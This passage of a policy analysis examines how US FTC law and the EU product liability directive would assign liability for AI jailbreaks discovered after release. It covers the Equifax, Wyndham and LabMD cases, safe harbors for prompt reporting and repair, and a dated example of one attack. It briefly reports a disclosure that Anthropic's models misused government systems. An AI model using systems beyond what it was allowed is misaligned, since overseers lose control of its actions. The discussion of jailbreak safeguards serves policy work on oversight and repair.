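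Suppose an unknown jailbreak would cause $50 million of harm, and the developer could pay $10 million for an extra search with a 1% chance of finding it. The search has an expected benefit of only $500,000, so skipping it looks reasonable unless it would probably find other serious jailbreaks too. If a researcher then reports the jailbreak, and a $200,000 fix would prevent most of the harm, leaving it unfixed becomes hard to defend.

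### Equifax and the missed patch

The best-known case of this kind involved Equifax, a credit reporting company that lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017. The flaw was in Apache Struts, free software that Equifax used on a website for consumer disputes. Most dates for this case come from the FTC's own account, but those of the patch and the first intrusion come from Forensic Legibility's *Consumer Data Access Authority Failure Through Unpatched Known Vulnerability at Equifax*.

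| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 7 | Apache discloses the flaw and releases a patch |
| March 9 | Equifax receives a government alert and tells over 400 employees to patch within 48 hours |
| March 11 | Equifax's own deadline passes |
| May 13 | The intrusion begins |
| Late July | Equifax notices suspicious traffic and takes the site offline |

The intruders broke into Equifax 67 days after the patch came out and 63 days after the company's own deadline for installing it. Equifax had not sent its instruction to install the patch to the employee responsible for the vulnerable system. It scanned its network within a week but missed the flaw because it had set up the scanner badly.

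The FTC alleged that Equifax had failed to check whether employees had installed the patch, had used an inadequate scan, and had stored passwords in readable text. It did not blame the company for the flaw itself, which was in other people's software. Equifax's 48-hour patching policy didn't protect it because nobody made sure that employees followed the policy. An AI developer's written promise to fix jailbreaks within 30 days would offer as little protection if nobody retested the model.

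Equifax settled for at least $575 million, or about $4 per person affected. The total included $300 million for a compensation fund, $175 million for states and territories, and a $100 million penalty paid to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The FTC couldn't impose a civil penalty in a case like this. Because Equifax settled, no court decided how many days' delay would have been too long.

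The FTC later cited Equifax when it threatened legal action against companies that left the Log4j flaw unpatched, according to Sophos' *FTC threatens legal action over unpatched Log4j and other vulns*. Since those companies only had to install an existing patch, a reasonable period for fixing a jailbreak could be longer.

It is also uncertain whether the unfairness test covers most jailbreaks. A case about an AI agent that leaks its users' data would be similar to existing cases. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to hurt a stranger, the developer could argue that the victim was not its consumer. The statute refers to injury to "consumers" without requiring them to be the company's own customers, and Equifax held data on many people who had never chosen to deal with it. But no court has applied the test to a jailbreak of this kind.

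### Fair notice after repeated attacks

A company might object that nobody told it which security measures the law required. The hotel company Wyndham made this argument after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They stole payment card details from more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points and let some hotels keep default passwords.

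The Third Circuit rejected the objection. The constitutional principle of fair notice requires that a company be able to tell what the law prohibits before it faces punishment. For a civil law that regulates business, the court required only that the company could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. It added that this possibility should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham at least after the second attack. The court didn't decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair.

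Hackers used similar methods each time, and the FTC alleged that Wyndham had failed to watch for malware left over from the first attack. A developer that blocks one version of a jailbreak and never tests for variants would be in a similar position when the next version works. The court also gave some weight to a nonbinding 2007 FTC guidebook that advised against many of the practices in the case. Public testing standards such as FAR.AI's could likewise help establish what a developer should have known, even if no law requires developers to meet them.

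Wyndham was entitled to so little notice partly because it had argued that the court should interpret the statute itself, without deferring to the FTC. When a regulator enforces its own reading of its own regulation, companies are entitled to know that reading with "ascertainable certainty". A regulator that writes a detailed jailbreak rule would therefore have to publish the judge, the severity scale and the retest before penalizing anyone for failing it.

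### Orders too vague to enforce

Even if a company's security was unreasonable, an order to make it reasonable may be unenforceable. LabMD, a medical testing company, exposed a file of personal information through a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer. The FTC ordered it to create a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such data. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the order in *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018).

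The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice. It then imagined the FTC returning to court because the company had left out some measure, "x". One expert testifies that every reasonable program includes x, and an equally qualified expert disagrees. The order doesn't settle the dispute. If the judge adds x to the order and the FTC later wants y, the judge ends up managing the company. The court held that penalties for disobeying a vague order could violate due process. At the time, those penalties could reach $41,484 a day, or about $1.2 million for a month.

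An order to "maintain reasonable safeguards against jailbreaks" would have the same weakness. The court suggested that a narrow order requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs would have been easy to enforce. A similarly narrow order for a jailbreak would require the model to pass a defined retest by a set date.

But a narrow order can go out of date as soon as attackers change methods. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reviewed 47 FTC data-security cases and found that settlement orders became more specific after LabMD but still included general duties so that they could last for 20 years. An order on jailbreaks could keep the pass mark fixed and name an independent body to update the attacks used in testing. The developer would then know what standard its model had to meet, though not which attacks it would face.

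The FTC can also write a rule that defines an unfair practice specifically, and seek penalties from companies that knowingly violate it. Without such a rule, a developer's first failure to fix a jailbreak might lead only to an order or a settlement, with civil penalties if it then disobeyed the order.

### Robustness claims that go out of date

Deception is a separate ground that depends on whether a company misled people about something that mattered to them, and the cost-benefit test for unfairness doesn't apply. In its case against Equifax, the FTC alleged deception as well as unfairness, because Equifax had promised "reasonable physical, technical and procedural safeguards" in its privacy policy. Wyndham warned in its policy that "guaranteed security" didn't exist but claimed to use industry-standard practices, and the FTC alleged that this claim was false. A general warning therefore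 may not excuse a false specific claim.

These companies' claims were allegedly false from the start. A claim about jailbreaks can be true at launch and mislead people later. Compare two sentences on a developer's website:

- "In March, testers made 1,000 attempts and found no successful jailbreak."
- "Our model blocks jailbreaks."

In October, after a researcher has shown the developer a technique that works 60% of the time, the first claim is still literally true but the second is false. Even the first could mislead customers if the developer keeps using it to advertise the model's current security without mentioning the new technique. The FTC would have a stronger case from the day the developer confirmed the report, because the developer would then be choosing to keep publishing the claim. But the FTC generally doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead, so a developer that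 hadn't read the report might still be liable.

The simplest way for a developer to avoid liability for deception is to date each claim, name the attacks it covers, and update or remove it after confirming a severe jailbreak. Publishing no test results would also avoid that liability but leave customers worse informed, so a jailbreak law should require developers to publish dated results.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiries into AI developers

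The FTC is now looking at AI developers' safeguards and marketing. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on September 30 that the investigation had begun that summer. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

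*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent the companies demands of more than 50 pages each on October 14. The FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. It could use them to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26.

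These demands for evidence are not findings that either company broke the law. As with the AI Office's requests, the incidents behind them mainly involved unreleased models, so the inquiries may not settle how the FTC treats a jailbreak of a public model. A lawsuit filed the same day as the October 14 demands bears more directly on the deception question. In it, a group of state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

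Curi also reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal group co-chaired by FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson, announced that all AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents and remedy them. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had misused government systems. A duty to remedy incidents "immediately" would face the same objection as the order against LabMD unless someone defines "incident" and "remedy".

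### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on compensation for harm from defective products and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Models released before then remain under the old law, though a later update that substantially modifies one would probably bring it under the new directive.

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive's explanatory text treats software as a product even when people use it over the internet, so the directive can cover a chatbot used in a browser, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't.

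Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to write malware that shut down a hospital, an injured patient could in principle claim, but the hospital could not.

The explanatory text also states that information is not a product. A developer might argue that it isn't liable when someone uses weapons instructions its AI system produced, because the instructions are information, like the contents of a book. The victim would reply that the defective product was the AI system, whose safeguards failed. Both arguments are plausible, and the directive doesn't settle the question.

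Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. No developer has made a model that can't be jailbroken, so the public can hardly expect one, and a single successful attack doesn't prove a defect. But if the model is defective, the directive expressly bars the developer from reducing what it owes by blaming the attacker. The explanatory text gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

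Tracing an injury to a jailbreak would be difficult, so the directive lets a victim with a plausible claim ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, such as records of conversations. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer refuses, or if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The developer can try to rebut the presumption in either case.

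### The date for judging a defect

A court judges an ordinary product mainly by the safety people could expect when the manufacturer first put it on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, the relevant date is when control ends. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore keeps control until it shuts the model down, and a court can judge the model's safety at any time before then by what people were entitled to expect at that time.

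The directive also provides two defenses that matter for later-found attacks. The first applies if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It would help developers little in most jailbreak cases, because the weakness was usually there from the start, undiscovered. Developers also can't use this defense if the defect is a lack of updates that were necessary for safety and within their control.

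The second is the development risk defense. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The exception for missing updates doesn't remove this defense, so a developer can still use it for an attack that no one could have discovered.

Under the explanatory text, the defense depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on having missed a published paper. Knowledge that emerges at any time while the manufacturer controls the product also counts. But the directive itself refers to the date of sale "or" the period of control, which gives developers some room to argue for the date of sale.

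A harder problem is what "discover" means. If nobody had tried the October technique by March, but a skilled team could have found it with existing methods, the defect was discoverable. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defenses they tested without any new scientific idea, so developers of similar defenses would probably fail to show that such a defect was undiscoverable. A victim could also argue that everyone knew the model had some undiscovered jailbreak. If a court accepted that, the legal defense would almost never work for AI models, but if it required knowledge of the exact prompt, the defense would nearly always work for a new attack. A sensible middle course would be to ask whether competent testers could have found the technique or a closely related one.

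EU countries may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defense, or remove it for particular types of product when the public interest justifies it. A developer could therefore owe compensation for an undiscoverable attack in one country but not in another.

### Should developers answer for attacks nobody foresaw?

Under strict liability, a developer is responsible for harm from an attack discovered later, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Supporters can point out that developers know their models best, control the safeguards and profit from sales, while a victim can do almost nothing to reduce the risk. The directive's explanatory text calls liability without fault "the sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.

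They can also argue that a developer would otherwise stop looking for jailbreaks. Suppose an undiscovered jailbreak has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, an expected harm of $10 million. A search costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of finding the jailbreak. A fix costs $1 million and removes the danger.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without a search | With a search |
|---|---|---|
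| Pays only for jailbreaks it knew about | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Pays for all harm, and victims trace every case | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Pays for all harm, but victims trace 10% of cases | $1 million | $3 million |

Under the first rule, the developer saves money by not looking for new jailbreaks. Strict liability makes looking worthwhile, but only if victims can trace the harm to the model in more than half of cases. With jailbreaks they often can't, so a strict liability rule would also have to require the developer to keep and search records of conversations.

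The argument about ignorance is also weaker against existing laws. The FTC faulted Equifax for a scan that missed the flaw, so a company can be at fault for an inadequate search. The EU's development risk defense depends on what anyone could have discovered. Both give a developer some reason to search for flaws without making it liable for every attack.

The main objection to strict responsibility is that it punishes a developer for an attack nobody could foresee. This objection is persuasive against fines, which are meant to discourage bad conduct. It is less persuasive against compensation, because someone has to bear the loss, and an injured stranger could foresee the attack even less than the developer. The developer also knew that some new attack was likely, and could buy insurance, raise its prices, or withhold the most dangerous capabilities. However, if the possible harm exceeds everything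 the developer owns, compensation can't fully deter the risk or repay the victims.

The other objection is that strict responsibility discourages disclosure. If every severe jailbreak led to a fine, a developer would have a reason to avoid outside testers and quietly fix the weaknesses it found itself, so other developers with the same weaknesses would not learn of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already dispute and delay outside findings, which suggests that this danger is real.

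### Safe harbors for prompt reporting and repair

A safe harbor, which protects a developer from a penalty if it meets set conditions, could answer the disclosure objection. Suppose the fine for a severe jailbreak is $10 million, and a developer finds one that the regulator has a 20% chance of hearing about some other way. The developer would pay $10 million if it reported the jailbreak, but only $2 million on average if it hid it. If the law waives the fine for developers that report within 72 hours and pass a retest by the deadline, a developer that meets both conditions pays no fine, while hiding the jailbreak still costs $2 million on average.

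But a developer could release a poorly tested model and rely on quick patches to avoid fines. So the protection should apply only if independent testers attacked the model properly before release, and it shouldn't cover techniques already in a shared catalog. It should also be weaker when attackers used a technique before the developer found it. Otherwise a developer could wait for others' reports and get the same protection as one that paid for its own search.

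The waiver should cover fines but not compensation, because prompt reporting does not undo an injury that happened before the fix. For claims under the EU directive, the waiver could not cover compensation anyway, since Article 15 prevents contracts and national laws from limiting what a manufacturer owes victims. A developer might therefore still worry that its report will help someone sue. The directive reduces that worry slightly, because a recall or an update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

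### The same attack on three dates

Suppose the example model goes on sale in March 2027. On October 1, a criminal starts using a jailbreak that nobody else knows about. On October 5, a researcher sends the developer a full report. By October 25, the developer has a fix that has passed a retest.

| When someone is hurt | FTC law | EU directive, if the model is defective |
|---|---|---|
| October 1 to 4: only the attacker knows | Probably no violation if the developer tested reasonably and its claims were accurate | Developer pays unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect |
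| October 5 to 24: the developer knows but has no fix | Depends on how quickly it acts and whether it limits the danger; an undated claim of strong resistance may be deceptive | Developer pays, and the development risk defense is probably gone |
| From October 25: a fix exists | Likely unfair if it delays the fix without good reason | Developer pays if it withholds the fix, but may escape if a customer doesn't install it |

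The two laws differ most in the middle period. If the developer restricted the affected feature on October 5 and finished the repair in 20 days, the FTC would have little basis for a complaint. Someone hurt on October 15 could still claim compensation under the directive, because it has no grace period for repairs. The developer therefore has a strong reason to switch off a dangerous feature at once, while it works on a permanent fix.

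After October 25, the directive is less help to people hurt by a model that runs on customers' computers, because the developer isn't liable for a missing update if the owner declined to install it. That is fair when the owner is the one hurt, but when the owner is the attacker, an injured stranger may be able to claim only from the attacker.
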